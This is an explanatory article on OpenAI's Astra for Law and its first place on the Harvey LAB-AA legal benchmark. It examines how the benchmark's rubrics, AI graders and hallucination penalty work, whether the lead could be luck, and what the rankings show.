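# OpenAI's Astra for Law and its first place in a test covering 24 areas of law

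## What OpenAI announced in November 2026

Astra for Law is a legal research and drafting product from OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. It combines one of the company's general-purpose AI models, a search index of US law, and instructions for legal analysis. OpenAI introduced it on September 17, 2026, for selected law firms only. On November 17, OpenAI released an updated version, reported that it had come first in a test covering 24 areas of law, and invited all customers of ChatGPT Enterprise, the edition of ChatGPT for organizations, to request access.

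### Three tests and two kinds of claim

OpenAI cited three tests in its announcement, *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* (2026), but did not make the same claim about all of them.

| Test | Who is behind it | What a system has to do | OpenAI's wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey LAB-AA | Artificial Analysis, with tasks from Harvey | Produce finished legal documents | "First", "state-of-the-art" |
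| LAB: USCL | Harvey and Grubel | Write briefs | "Top performer" |
| Legal Research Bench | Vals AI | Answer research questions from the right US sources | "Top performer" |

OpenAI's claim about LAB-AA is definite, because a state-of-the-art result is the best anyone has so far reported on a test. "Top performer" is looser and could describe a system that tied for first or came third. OpenAI used "first" only for LAB-AA, which suggests that it had no clear first place on the other two tests. This is a guess from word choice, and the leaderboards could prove it wrong. The cautious reading is that OpenAI reported one first place and two good results of unstated rank.

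The announcement's title is broader than its results. The tests covered drafting documents, writing briefs and researching US law, which are a large part of lawyers' work, but they didn't include interviewing clients or arguing in court.

Enterprise customers can now request Astra for Law, but they do not get it automatically. The offer does not cover solo practitioners with an ordinary ChatGPT subscription, because they are not Enterprise customers.

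### An update to a September product

Astra for Law is neither a new product nor a new AI model that OpenAI trained on law, though a lawyer who first heard of it in November could easily mistake it for either. This matters when interpreting the test results.

A model is a trained system that takes in text, and often images or files, and replies with text. OpenAI built the September version of Astra for Law on a model called GPT-6 Astra, which it had released earlier that month. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* presents that model as a tool for every kind of business work, from software engineering to science to reading financial statements. A configuration is a model together with the instructions, tools and settings it runs with. Two configurations of the same model can perform quite differently.

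Astra for Law is a configuration of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026) described it as the model combined with "settings, tools, and context tailored for professional legal work". In the technology press, Riley (2026) wrote in *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, a GPT-6 configuration for legal research* that it was not a new model, and that OpenAI had added a legal search index and a set of instructions to an existing one.

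In September, OpenAI released Astra for Law only to selected firms, through what it calls a Trusted Access program. The firms picked it from the model menu in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's tool for agents that write code and do other computer work. In *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, with early access for select firms*, Lewallen (2026) named Sullivan & Cromwell, Latham and Ropes among the firms working with OpenAI. These are very large practices. According to Riley, OpenAI engineers embedded at individual firms had been building custom tools there, which is help that an ordinary customer should not count on. The tool at Sullivan & Cromwell uses the firm's negotiating playbooks and selected precedents to review a new deal, then proposes changes to the contract.

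OpenAI built those custom tools on ChatGPT Enterprise, and they are not part of Astra for Law. Many of the other products released on the same day in September are also separate from it, including 26 plugins that connect ChatGPT to software many firms already use, such as Relativity, Clio and iManage. OpenAI markets all of these to lawyers together, so a lawyer who hears a colleague praise "OpenAI's legal product" should ask which one the colleague means. The test results in the November announcement cover only Astra for Law.

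OpenAI also promised a version for its API, which lets other companies' software use its models, and named the legal technology companies Harvey and Legora as customers for it. At the September launch, that version had no release date or price. Once it is available, lawyers could use Astra for Law inside another company's product.

The November update almost certainly runs on a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra. *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, Artificial Analysis' live leaderboard for the test, lists the winning entry as "Astra for Law 6.2 (Max)", released in November 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra has its own entry with the same release month, while the older GPT-6 Astra dates from September. The number 6.2 also appears in the web address of OpenAI's announcement.

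Any figure that OpenAI published for Astra for Law in September describes the older model in its legal configuration, so it isn't directly comparable with a November figure. The "Max" in the label is a setting for how much reasoning the model does before it finishes. Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6.2 Astra separately at Medium, High, Xhigh and Max, with different scores and costs at each. Astra for Law came first at Max, and it may do worse for a firm that runs it at a lower setting to save time or money.

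### The companies behind the tests

Harvey causes the most confusion because it has several roles in this story. It is a startup that sells AI software to law firms and corporate legal departments for work ranging from litigation to mergers. It builds on OpenAI's models, and its president, Gabe Pereyra, praised GPT‑6 Astra's structured drafts in OpenAI's customer story *Harvey turns legal context into stronger drafts with GPT‑6 Astra* (2026). Harvey also created the Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB).

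A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, marked in a fixed way, so that people can compare systems. The "agent" in the name refers to a system that works through a task in many steps, opening files and revising drafts, where a simple chatbot would answer once. Harvey released LAB openly to give AI developers, researchers and law firms a shared measure of progress. It published no leaderboard at first because it expected the tasks to change and wanted to work with outside partners on baseline results.

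In one representative public task, the system receives an internal memo and a set of contracts from a company that is up for sale. It has to find every clause that restricts a transfer of the contract or takes effect when the company changes hands, and write a report for the team handling the deal. Graders then mark the report against a rubric, which is a list of yes-or-no requirements. One requirement might be that the report identifies a particular contract as needing the other party's consent, and a report that misses this would fail the requirement even if it were well written.

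The first-place claim is based on Harvey LAB-AA, a test that Artificial Analysis launched in July 2026 as its own version of Harvey's benchmark. Artificial Analysis tests AI models and publishes rankings of them. *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes the test, which has 120 tasks that Harvey wrote and keeps private.

Artificial Analysis also changed the harness, the software that gives a model its files, carries out its commands and returns the results until the work is done. A model needs a harness because it cannot open a folder or save a Word document by itself, and the choice of harness affects the score. Artificial Analysis uses its own, called Stirrup. To see more of the model's raw ability, it leaves out the special document-making tools that Harvey supplies.

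Vals AI, another testing company, runs Legal Research Bench, the third test in OpenAI's announcement. It also runs HLAB-Vals, a second version of Harvey's benchmark that uses Harvey's harness and tools with some improvements by Vals AI. Vals AI warns that HLAB-Vals results are not comparable with those of LAB-AA, the Artificial Analysis version on which OpenAI placed first. A buyer therefore learns little from a vendor's score "on Harvey's benchmark" unless the vendor says which leaderboard it comes from, since the two use different software and different marking.

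As Riley noted, a system does well on Legal Research Bench by finding the right authority and the right passage inside it. An authority is a source of law that a lawyer can cite to a court, such as a statute or the decision in an earlier case. It is binding if the court must follow it and persuasive if the court may follow it but does not have to. For example, a ruling by Ohio's highest court on Ohio law binds the state's lower courts, while a Texas judge with a similar case may find it helpful or ignore it. Legal research therefore involves more than finding text on the right subject.

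Grubel has the smallest part: it developed the brief-writing test, LAB: USCL, together with Harvey.

Harvey wrote the tasks for LAB-AA and helped to develop LAB: USCL, and it is also a customer of OpenAI, whose product it helped to measure. For LAB-AA, this is fairly weak evidence of bias, because Artificial Analysis ran the test and a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic led it at the launch in July. Possible bias in the rubrics is harder to dismiss, because they reflect Harvey's view of what good legal work contains, which it forms partly while building a product on OpenAI's models. A firm with different house standards might rank the same documents differently.

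### First overall, on the day of release

In the summary line of its announcement, OpenAI says that Astra for Law "ranked first in a launch evaluation spanning 24 areas of law". This is a single ranking over all the tasks together, so it doesn't show that the system is the best in each area, such as tax or bankruptcy.

A system could take first place overall on LAB-AA while failing every task in most areas of law. The test has five tasks in each of its 24 areas, so a system that did perfect work in six areas and failed every task in the other eighteen would score 25%, which is higher than the 20.8% that put Astra for Law first. Nothing suggests that the real results are this uneven, but the overall rank cannot rule it out. Artificial Analysis publishes a chart of scores by practice area, which a bankruptcy lawyer should check before relying on the overall rank. With only five tasks per area,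 though, a single task can change a system's score in that area by 20 percentage points.

"Launch evaluation" has no standard meaning in AI testing, but here it most likely means that Artificial Analysis tested the updated version in time for its release and OpenAI reported its rank as of that day. Artificial Analysis marks the scores as its own independent measurements, not OpenAI's. The word "launch" limits the claim to the release date, which matters because developers release new models every few weeks and any of them could take first place. Astra for Law still held first place on December 3, 2026, and the current leaderboard shows whether it still does.

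A firm that is deciding whether to request access still has several questions to settle, and the answer to each depends partly on the one before:

1. What must a system do to earn credit on a LAB-AA task, and who decides whether it has?
2. How far ahead of its rivals is Astra for Law, and how often does even the best system produce work that meets every requirement?
3. How does the product find and use legal authorities, and how well did it do on research and brief writing, where OpenAI claimed less than first place?
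4. How does a firm get access, and which settings and agreements must it have in place before any client's documents go in?
5. How can the firm try the product on matters whose outcome it already knows, and how much checking will a lawyer have to do before relying on its work?

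## How the 24-area test is built and scored

A system earns full credit for a task on Harvey LAB-AA only if its work meets every requirement on a list of about 55 and doesn't misstate the facts in the client's file. Three AI models, not lawyers, grade the work. Harvey designed the tasks and the all-or-nothing rule for its benchmark, LAB, and Artificial Analysis later added the three graders and the check on facts.

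### What Harvey built

LAB has 1,250 tasks in 24 areas of law. Experts wrote more than 75,000 yes-or-no criteria for grading the tasks, an average of a little over 60 per task.

*Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark*, by Harvey researchers Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026), describes each task as a request from a law firm partner to an associate. The instructions average fifty words and cover what the partner needs, but not how to produce it. The system also receives the client's file, which can include contracts, emails and the firm's own templates. Some of the documents are irrelevant, and a single legal problem may be spread across several of them. The system must produce finished work that a partner could review, such as a memo or a marked-up contract.

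The file is supposed to contain everything the system needs. The system may have to know some law, but it doesn't have to look any up, so LAB mainly tests reading and drafting and is a weak test of legal research.

Harvey started from real matters that practicing lawyers had handled and split them into the assignments an associate would typically get. To produce so many tasks, it also developed a way to generate documents and scenarios. The files are therefore at least partly invented and, unlike with real files, the people who wrote the rubrics knew which problems were there because they had planted them.

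The 24 areas include these:

| Kind of work | Practice areas |
|---|---|
| Deals and companies | Mergers and acquisitions, capital markets, corporate governance, venture capital, investment funds, structured finance, real estate |
| Disputes and insolvency | Litigation, international arbitration, bankruptcy and restructuring |
| Regulation | Antitrust, data privacy and cybersecurity, energy and natural resources, environment, healthcare and life sciences, international trade and sanctions |
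| Other | Employment, immigration, intellectual property, tax, trusts and estates |

Tasks vary a lot even within one area. Marten (2026), in *harveyai/lab*, lists two public healthcare tasks, extracting the key terms from an informed-consent form and drafting a management services agreement. A junior associate could probably finish the first in a morning. Harbor, a platform for running AI benchmarks, also lists tasks such as finding evidence of contamination in site reports and writing a trade compliance policy for a company's international sales.

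### One task from instruction to grade

Harvey's best-documented example concerns the planned $458 million sale of a fictional company, Crestview Software Solutions. A partner asks the system to search the data room, the documents a seller opens to the buyer's lawyers, for change-of-control provisions. These might, for example, let a customer cancel its contract when the company changes owners, or make a loan due immediately.

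The data room contains eight important contracts, along with documents that may or may not be relevant, such as an annual report and a deferred compensation plan. The system has to work out which files matter and then write a memo for the deal team and the board. The memo needs a summary, an analysis of each contract, a severity rating for each risk, and advice on what to do about it.

The rubric for this memo has 57 criteria, which cover nine legal issues that Harvey planted in the files. Each issue has four to nine criteria on matters such as the underlying facts, the severity rating, the money at stake and the recommended action. Some criteria are easy to meet, such as identifying that a license called Pinnacle stops being exclusive after a change of control. Others take more work, such as adding up the financial exposure across all the contracts or reconciling agreements that define "change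 of control" differently.

An AI model then marks each criterion as pass or fail, and the task counts as complete only if all 57 pass. A memo would fail, for example, if it met 56 criteria but rated one risk as medium where the rubric requires high.

LAB results come in two forms, which can differ widely. The criterion pass rate is the share of all criteria that a system meets. The all-pass rate is the share of tasks on which it meets every criterion.

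### What Artificial Analysis changed

Artificial Analysis has since replaced the July version of LAB-AA with version 1.1, which it built together with Harvey.

| | LAB | LAB-AA at launch | LAB-AA v1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,250 | 120, private | 120, private, revised |
| Harness | Harvey's, with tools for making documents | Stirrup, without those tools | Stirrup, without those tools |
| Grader | One or more AI models | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 |
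| To pass a task | Meet every criterion | Meet every criterion | Meet every criterion, with no material hallucination |

Keeping the tasks private makes the scores more trustworthy. If a developer's training data included the public tasks and their rubrics, even by accident, its model could do well on them from memory.

According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, each system works in an isolated computer environment with no internet connection and has up to 200 turns to finish. It cannot ask what an ambiguous instruction means, as an associate would ask a partner, so it has to make a reasonable assumption and record it. If it gives up or runs out of turns, it scores zero.

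Some of the rules have little to do with law. A system must save its work under the exact filename in the instructions, and Artificial Analysis treats a file with a slightly different name as missing. In one public example the required name is "coc-analysis-report.docx", so a report saved as "coc-report.docx" would earn nothing on LAB-AA. Artificial Analysis acknowledges that this rule can make its scores lower than Harvey's. When the task is to mark up a contract, the instructions require Word's tracked changes, and a system that imitates them with colored text may lose marks.

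The largest change in version 1.1 is a check for hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements that an AI model presents as fact. In earlier studies by Harvey, hallucinations were a main reason legal professionals chose one of two otherwise thorough pieces of work over the other. A task now scores zero if the work contains one material hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a point of substance. Minor errors don't affect the score.

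The check has two stages. First, an AI judge compares the work with the client's file and lists statements that look false, with evidence for each. A second judge then tries to refute every item, and only the items it can't refute count. The check covers three kinds of error: statements that contradict the file, quotations or content that the file doesn't contain, and specific claims about the matter that have no basis in the file.

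LAB-AA's hallucination count does not cover the law. A memo could cite a court decision that doesn't exist, and the error would go undetected unless a rubric criterion happened to catch it. Lawyers have good reason to fear invented citations more than almost any other AI error, and a low count does not show that a system's citations are safe to rely on.

LAB-AA scores from before version 1.1 are not comparable with later ones, and an undated score could be either an all-pass rate or a criterion pass rate. Artificial Analysis presented the all-pass rate as its primary measure when it launched the test in July. But according to its methodology, version 1.1 moved the headline away from the criterion pass rate, so it presumably switched to that measure in between. A score near 90% is certainly a criterion pass rate, because no system has come close to that on the all-pass rate.

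### Who does the grading

Human experts wrote the criteria, but AI models apply them. In version 1.1, each of three AI judges receives the instructions, the finished work and the criteria, and marks each criterion pass or fail. If two of the three pass the work on every criterion, the task earns two-thirds of a point, which reflects disagreement between the judges rather than credit for work that is two-thirds finished.

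Artificial Analysis has checked its judges against other AI models, but it describes no comparison of their rubric verdicts with lawyers' verdicts. It tested the original Gemini judge against a panel of leading models. For version 1.1, it checked whether each of the three judges favored models from its own developer, found minimal bias, and averaged their verdicts to reduce what remained. Agreement among models is some evidence of reliability, but models can make the same mistakes. For example, all three judges might accept a recommendation that sounds sensible but that an experienced deal lawyer would reject.

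Small grading errors can have a large effect under an all-or-nothing rule. Suppose a judge wrongly fails 1% of the criteria that a piece of work meets, and that these errors fall at random. A flawless memo with 55 criteria would then pass all of them only about 58% of the time. Errors in the other direction let flawed work pass. Outsiders can't tell which kind of error is more common without comparing the judge's grades with lawyers' grades, so the scores are safer to use for ranking systems than as a measure of the share of work a partner would approve.

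Another concern is that the hallucination check relies on GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model. If GPT-6 Sol misses more errors in the writing of related models, the check would favor OpenAI's products, including Astra for Law. Artificial Analysis chose GPT-6 Sol after comparing alternatives and found it effective at catching material hallucinations, but the bias test it describes covered the panel that grades the rubric, not the hallucination checker. A similar test of the checker could settle whether it is biased.

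### Why a system can meet 90% of the criteria and fail most tasks

Arithmetic explains most of the gap between the two measures. If a system has the same chance *p* of meeting each criterion, and the criteria are independent, its chance of meeting all *n* is *pⁿ*.

LAB has a little over 60 criteria per task, and missing one is enough to fail the task. With 62 criteria, a system that meets each one 95% of the time would pass about 4% of its tasks (0.95⁶²), and a system that meets each one 99% of the time would pass about 54%. The first system misses three criteria per task on average, while the second misses fewer than one on average and often misses none.

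Rubrics in LAB-AA v1.1 have between 44 and 90 criteria. Under the same assumptions, a system with a 95% chance of meeting each criterion would pass about 10% of tasks with 44 criteria and about 1% of tasks with 90. So one practice area can look much harder than another partly because its rubrics are longer.

Real criteria are correlated, which usually raises the all-pass rate. In the Crestview task, a system that overlooks one of the nine issues will probably fail all four to nine criteria attached to it. Suppose every criterion belongs to one of the nine issues, and a system that spots an issue meets all of its criteria. If the system spots each issue 95% of the time, it passes 0.95⁹ of such tasks, or about 63%. If the 57 criteria were independent and it met each one 95% of the time, it would pass about 5%. The average share of criteria met is the same in both cases, but when the misses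 are grouped by issue, more tasks have none.

Differences in difficulty have a similar effect. A system that meets 99% of criteria on the easier half of its tasks and 91% on the harder half still averages 95%. If each task has 62 criteria, it would pass about 27% of the tasks, almost all of them from the easier half.

A system could meet about 95% of the criteria and still pass no tasks if its misses were spread so evenly that every task had two or three. Faulty criteria can spread misses like this. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) reports that Harvey removed 17 unsolvable criteria from its private set of 120 tasks. These were roughly a quarter of 1% of the criteria, so they would barely change a criterion pass rate. But if each had been in a different task, one task in seven would have been impossible to pass. Artificial Analysis appears to have used the same private set, and version 1.1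 includes Harvey's improvements to it, which is another reason not to compare the new scores with the old.

In the July launch results, only four of the 28 models that Artificial Analysis tested met more than 90% of the criteria: three Claude models from Anthropic, and GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. The third column below is a calculation that assumes the criteria are independent and each task has 55 of them, the median in version 1.1.

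| Model, July 2026 | Criteria met | Tasks passed if criteria were independent | Tasks actually passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 93.6% | 2.6% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 0.6% | 7.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 91.0% | 0.6% | 7.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 5.0% |

All four models passed at least five times as many tasks as they would have if each missed requirement were independent of the others, so their misses were strongly concentrated in the same tasks. Even so, the best of them, Claude Fable 5, failed about 86% of the tasks while meeting 94% of the expert requirements, and a vendor could correctly quote either figure. Of the 28 models, 13 passed no tasks.

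### The dispute over all-or-nothing grading

Harvey defends the strict rule by pointing to how lawyers use the work. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report that finds eight of the ten risks in a deal is not 80% useful, because one of the missing risks could change the price or come to light only after the sale has closed. A lawyer who receives such a report also doesn't know that two risks are missing, let alone which ones. To find them, the lawyer has to go back through the contracts, which is much of the work the system was supposed to save.

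The argument is strongest for missing issues and weaker for many of the other criteria. Rubrics also cover severity ratings and formatting choices, and under the rule, failing any one of them fails the task. A formatting mistake therefore counts as much as a missed issue, though it takes only a minute to fix. Two experienced lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether a clause poses a medium or high risk, so a system can fail for giving a reasonable rating that differs from the rubric's.

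Partly right work can also save time. If a lawyer needs ten hours to write a memo from scratch, but four to check and repair a draft that misses three of 57 criteria, the draft saves six hours even though it scores zero on the all-pass rate. The actual repair time depends on what is missing, which neither the all-pass rate nor the criterion pass rate measures.

Artificial Analysis has partly answered this objection by publishing a near-pass rate, which counts work that misses at most one criterion, or at most two. A material hallucination still reduces the score to zero. For a firm whose lawyers will review everything, the near-pass rate is probably the most useful published measure, because it separates drafts that need small repairs from those that need rewriting. The all-pass rate is better for estimating how often work could go out without corrections.

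Others think that yes-or-no criteria are too lenient. Thomson Reuters (2026), which sells legal AI and promotes its own benchmark, argued that a response can identify the right legal doctrine but apply it wrongly, or cite a real authority that doesn't support the point. An experienced lawyer reading the whole document would see such failures, but a score based only on yes-or-no criteria can hide them. The argument serves the company's interests, but it is sound. Even a perfect score does not mean that the work is good, because a rubric covers only the errors its writers anticipated.

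### The first results, in May 2026

Harvey published its first LAB scores on May 26, 2026, less than three weeks after releasing the benchmark. It used a separate set of tasks that it had held back, and graded each piece of work several times with models from different developers. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026), in *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark*, reported these all-pass rates:

| Model | Developer | All-pass rate |
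|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 5.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 2.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Google | 0.8% |

Newer models have long since overtaken these, and the setup differed from LAB-AA's, so the gap between 2.1% and Astra for Law's current score does not measure OpenAI's progress. Better results also cost more. Claude Opus 4.7 took about 22 minutes and cost about $51 per task, roughly three times GPT-5.5's cost.

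Systems that checked a draft and then revised it had all-pass rates 1.5 percentage points higher on average, and those that drafted without any later review had rates 1.2 points lower. These differences are large given that the best score is 7.1%. They are correlations, though, and a better model may be more likely to check its work.

When Grupen and colleagues sorted the practice areas into three groups of equal size, a different model led each one. Claude Opus 4.7 was best at corporate transactions and funds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at privacy, tax and private-client work. GPT-5.5, which had come fourth overall, led in regulated industries and emerging companies. Harvey concluded that firms should use several models, a recommendation that favors its own product, which can switch between them.

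The evidence for that conclusion is weak. If the three groups made up the whole set, GPT-5.5 could have passed at most about 6% of the tasks in the group it led, even if all its passes were in that group. A lead at that level may reflect a difference of only a few tasks. Above the Law's *Some Thoughts On Harvey's Launch Of 'LAB,' An Open-Source, Long-Horizon Benchmark* (2026) suggested that firms ask vendors for their results in particular LAB practice areas. That is reasonable, provided firms also ask how many tasks each result covers.

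## What first place on the test shows

Astra for Law came first on Harvey LAB-AA, as OpenAI said, with a score of 20.8%, meaning that about one in five pieces of its work met every requirement. GPT-6.2 Astra, almost certainly the model it runs on, came second at 15.0% without the legal configuration. Astra for Law is probably the best of the tested systems at this kind of drafting, but its lead over the plain model is only seven tasks out of 120, which could be luck. Its lead over other companies' models depends heavily on the penalty for hallucinations.

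### The score and the runners-up

Artificial Analysis ran the test, not OpenAI, and it lists the result on its public leaderboard. On December 3, 2026, a little over two weeks after the release, Artificial Analysis listed these scores, among others:

| Rank | System and effort setting | Developer | Score | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
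| 1 | Astra for Law 6.2 (Max) | OpenAI | 20.8% | 94.4% | 0.03 | $7.33 |
| 2 | GPT-6.2 Astra (Max) | OpenAI | 15.0% | 93.8% | 0.06 | $6.35 |
| 3 | GPT-6.2 Astra (High) | OpenAI | 13.3% | 92.5% | 0.03 | $3.86 |
| 4 | Muse Wonder Full (Max) | Meta | 13.1% | 95.5% | 0.62 | Not listed |
| 5 | GPT-6.2 Astra (Xhigh) | OpenAI | 12.8% | 92.7% | 0.03 | $4.31 |
| 6 | GPT-6.2 Sol (Max) | OpenAI | 11.1% | 91.5% | 0.05 | $1.92 |
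| 8 | Grok 4.7 (Xhigh) | SpaceXAI | 9.4% | 92.8% | 0.74 | $8.20 |
| 10 | Muse Spark 1.3 (Max) | Meta | 8.9% | 96.0% | 1.68 | $3.43 |
| 11 | GPT-6 Astra (Max) | OpenAI | 8.6% | 90.6% | 0.03 | $13.67 |
| 13 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | Anthropic | 7.2% | 91.0% | 0.75 | $39.84 |

The score is the all-pass rate after the hallucination penalty. Each task is worth 0.83 percentage points, so 20.8% equals 25 tasks and 15.0% equals 18. Both totals can include thirds of a task because the three judges sometimes disagree. The best system from another company, Meta's Muse Wonder Full, finished nearly eight points, or about nine tasks, behind Astra for Law.

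Outsiders can't repeat the test because the tasks are private. Astra for Law also had no public API, so OpenAI presumably arranged access for Artificial Analysis.

The cost figures are based on the amount of text each system read and wrote, not on what a firm pays for ChatGPT Enterprise. By these figures, the legal configuration added about a dollar per task. Maxwell's company profile *Harvey* (2025) puts the average billing rate of American attorneys in 2024 at $313 an hour, so a dollar covers only about 11 seconds of a lawyer's time. GPT-6.2 Sol costs $5.41 less per task than Astra for Law, but it saves the firm money only if its drafts take no more than an extra minute to review.

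The effort setting probably matters more than the cost. The plain GPT-6.2 Astra scored 15.0% at Max but only 8.1% at Medium. If Astra for Law's score fell by the same proportion, it would be about 11% at Medium. This is a guess, because only its Max run appears near the top of the leaderboard. A firm should find out which setting its lawyers will use.

The test's top rank also changes quickly. DoNews' *Grok 4.7 在 Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 上排名第一* (2026) reported on October 10 that SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 had taken the lead, but by December 3 it was eighth. On the December figures, Grok 4.7 had led Muse Spark 1.3 by two-thirds of a task, the difference made by two judges' verdicts. Astra for Law's lead is about ten times as large, but a rank that may last only a few weeks is still a poor reason for a firm to sign a long contract.

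### What the legal configuration added

Nearly all of the other leading entries are bare models, without the legal instructions, settings and search index that come with Astra for Law.

The test is a fair comparison for a firm choosing between Astra for Law and a general-purpose chatbot. It is less useful for a firm choosing between legal products, because a rival company could also write legal instructions for its model, and the ranking doesn't show how much those instructions would help. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 7.2% on its own, but a legal product built on it might score much higher.

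The plain GPT-6.2 Astra is the best available control, because it ran at the same effort setting on the same tasks. Together with the September model, it allows a rough division of the credit:

| System, all at Max | Score | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 8.6% | |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 15.0% | 6.4 points, from the newer model |
| Astra for Law 6.2 (November) | 20.8% | 5.8 points, from the legal configuration |

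The newer model and the legal configuration contributed about equally to the improvement. A firm that already has GPT-6.2 Astra has most of what produced the first-place score, and it might get some of the rest by writing good instructions of its own.

The 5.8-point gain is for the whole configuration, so the results don't show how much the search index and the instructions each contributed. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a sandbox with no internet connection, but doesn't specify whether Astra for Law could still search its index, which might run on OpenAI's own servers. Even if it could, the index probably helped little, because the tasks don't require legal research. The gain more likely came from the instructions, which could, for instance, make the model check every contract before it drafts. Running the test again with the index turned off would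 show how much the index contributed.

The configuration hardly changed the average quality of the work. The share of criteria met rose from 93.8% to 94.4%, so on a rubric with 55 criteria, the average number missed fell from about 3.4 to 3.1.

Yet the number of fully successful tasks rose by 39%, from 18 to 25. A rise that large doesn't require much better drafts, because a task counts as a success only if the draft meets every criterion. If criteria were independent, a system's chance of meeting all 55 would rise by a factor of (0.944/0.938)⁵⁵, or about 1.42, close to the actual increase. Real criteria aren't independent, so the match may be a coincidence.

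Fewer hallucinations explain very little of the gain. The plain model had about seven material hallucinations over the 120 tasks, and Astra for Law had about four. Since most tasks fail on the rubric anyway, removing three hallucinations would probably add less than one passing task.

A separate test also suggests that the underlying model is strong. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first with 19.3% on 206 difficult tasks, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 16.4%. The ranking is only weak evidence about legal work, because the tasks cover 11 fields, including chip design and biology as well as law. They also called OpenAI's newest models "extremely unpleasant to work with". LAB-AA can't detect that problem, because each system works alone and nobody discusses drafts with it.

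### Whether the lead could be luck

The 120 tasks are a sample of the legal work that Harvey could have chosen, and a different 120 would have produced different scores. The usual 95% margin of error for a score *p* on *n* tasks is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For Astra for Law's 20.8%, that is about 7 points either way, so its true success rate on work like this could plausibly be from 14% to 28%.

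If the two leading scores were independent, the 5.8-point gap between them would have a margin of error of 9.7 points. The plain model could then be better by almost 4 points, or Astra for Law by more than 15. With no other information, the odds that Astra for Law is truly better would be about seven to one, which falls short of the usual scientific standard.

The scores aren't independent, though, because both systems did the same tasks. If Harvey chose an easy set, both scores would rise and the gap might not change. Only the tasks that one system passes and the other fails help to decide which is better, and if there are few of those, a lead of seven is more convincing.

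Suppose for simplicity that every task is a clear pass or fail. Astra for Law passed 25 and the plain model passed 18, but the overlap between them could be large or small. If the systems were equally good, each task on which they differ would be like a coin toss, which gives these probabilities:

| Tasks only Astra for Law passed | Tasks only the plain model passed | Chance of a gap this large, in either direction, if the systems were equally good |
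|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 1.6% |
| 8 | 1 | 3.9% |
| 9 | 2 | 6.5% |
| 12 | 5 | 14% |
| 21 | 14 | 31% |

By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if the chance is below 5%. The lead meets that standard only if the plain model passed at most one task that Astra for Law failed. This seems unlikely because a model's output varies from run to run, and even two runs of the same system would probably each pass a few tasks that the other failed. The lower rows of the table are more likely to be correct, which would make the lead suggestive but not conclusive.

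Artificial Analysis runs each system only once per task, so the published scores do not show how much results would vary on a second attempt. The plain model scored half a point lower at Xhigh than at High, even though Xhigh allows more reasoning, probably because of random variation between runs. Artificial Analysis has the task-by-task results and could publish the overlap without revealing the tasks. Running each system several more times would help even more.

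Astra for Law's lead over most other systems is more certain. Even if the scores were independent, chance would be unlikely to explain its lead over GPT-6.2 Sol, in sixth place, or anything below it. The entries in second through fifth place scored too close to Astra for Law to show which is better. Three are settings of the plain GPT-6.2 Astra, and the fourth is Muse Wonder Full. The top score on a long leaderboard also tends to include some good luck, so Astra for Law would be more likely to score lower than higher on a second run.

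Scores for individual practice areas are far less reliable because each area has only five tasks. A system that passes one of the five could have a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 72%. If Astra for Law were equally good in all 24 areas, it would still score zero in seven or eight of them and 60% or more in one or two by chance. An employment lawyer therefore can't tell from a score of zero or 60% in employment law whether the product is good at it.

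Some areas also have easier tasks than others. On HLAB-Vals, the separate version of Harvey's benchmark, Vals AI found that models completed an average of 30.5% of tasks in energy and natural resources, which is higher than the best model's overall score. A high score in an area is therefore informative only when compared with other systems' scores in the same area.

### Why the hallucination penalty matters so much

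Three of Meta's models met a larger share of the criteria than Astra for Law did. Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0%, the most of any system in the top 15, but came tenth because it averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task, and a single one is enough to reduce a task's score to zero.

Without the penalty, Muse Wonder Full might have come first, depending on how its hallucinations were distributed. It averaged 0.62 material hallucinations per task. If these were spread randomly across tasks, about 54% of its tasks would have had none, and its score without the penalty would have been about 24% instead of 13.1%. The same calculation gives Astra for Law between 21% and 22%. But hallucinations probably cluster in certain tasks, which would leave more tasks with none. If 70% of Muse Wonder Full's tasks had none, its score without the penalty would have been about 19%, and Astra for Law would still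 have led.

A severe penalty for hallucinations makes sense in legal work. A missing risk and an invented fact can both mislead a client, but to check for invented facts, a reviewer has to compare every statement with the file. If the test detects hallucinations accurately, a firm should prefer this ranking to one that ignores them.

Any bias in the checker, itself an OpenAI model, therefore matters a great deal. The results divide sharply by developer. The eight OpenAI entries in the top 15 have between 0.03 and 0.09 material hallucinations per task, while the seven from other companies have between 0.36 and 1.68, so the lowest rate among the other companies is four times OpenAI's highest.

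OpenAI may have trained its models to stick to what is in the file. A lenient checker alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large, but even some leniency toward OpenAI's models could change the order near the top. Lawyers could check for such leniency by reviewing a sample of the flagged and unflagged statements.

None of this affects the comparison between Astra for Law and plain GPT-6.2 Astra, which come from the same developer and both have very low counts.

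### Other runs of Harvey's benchmark

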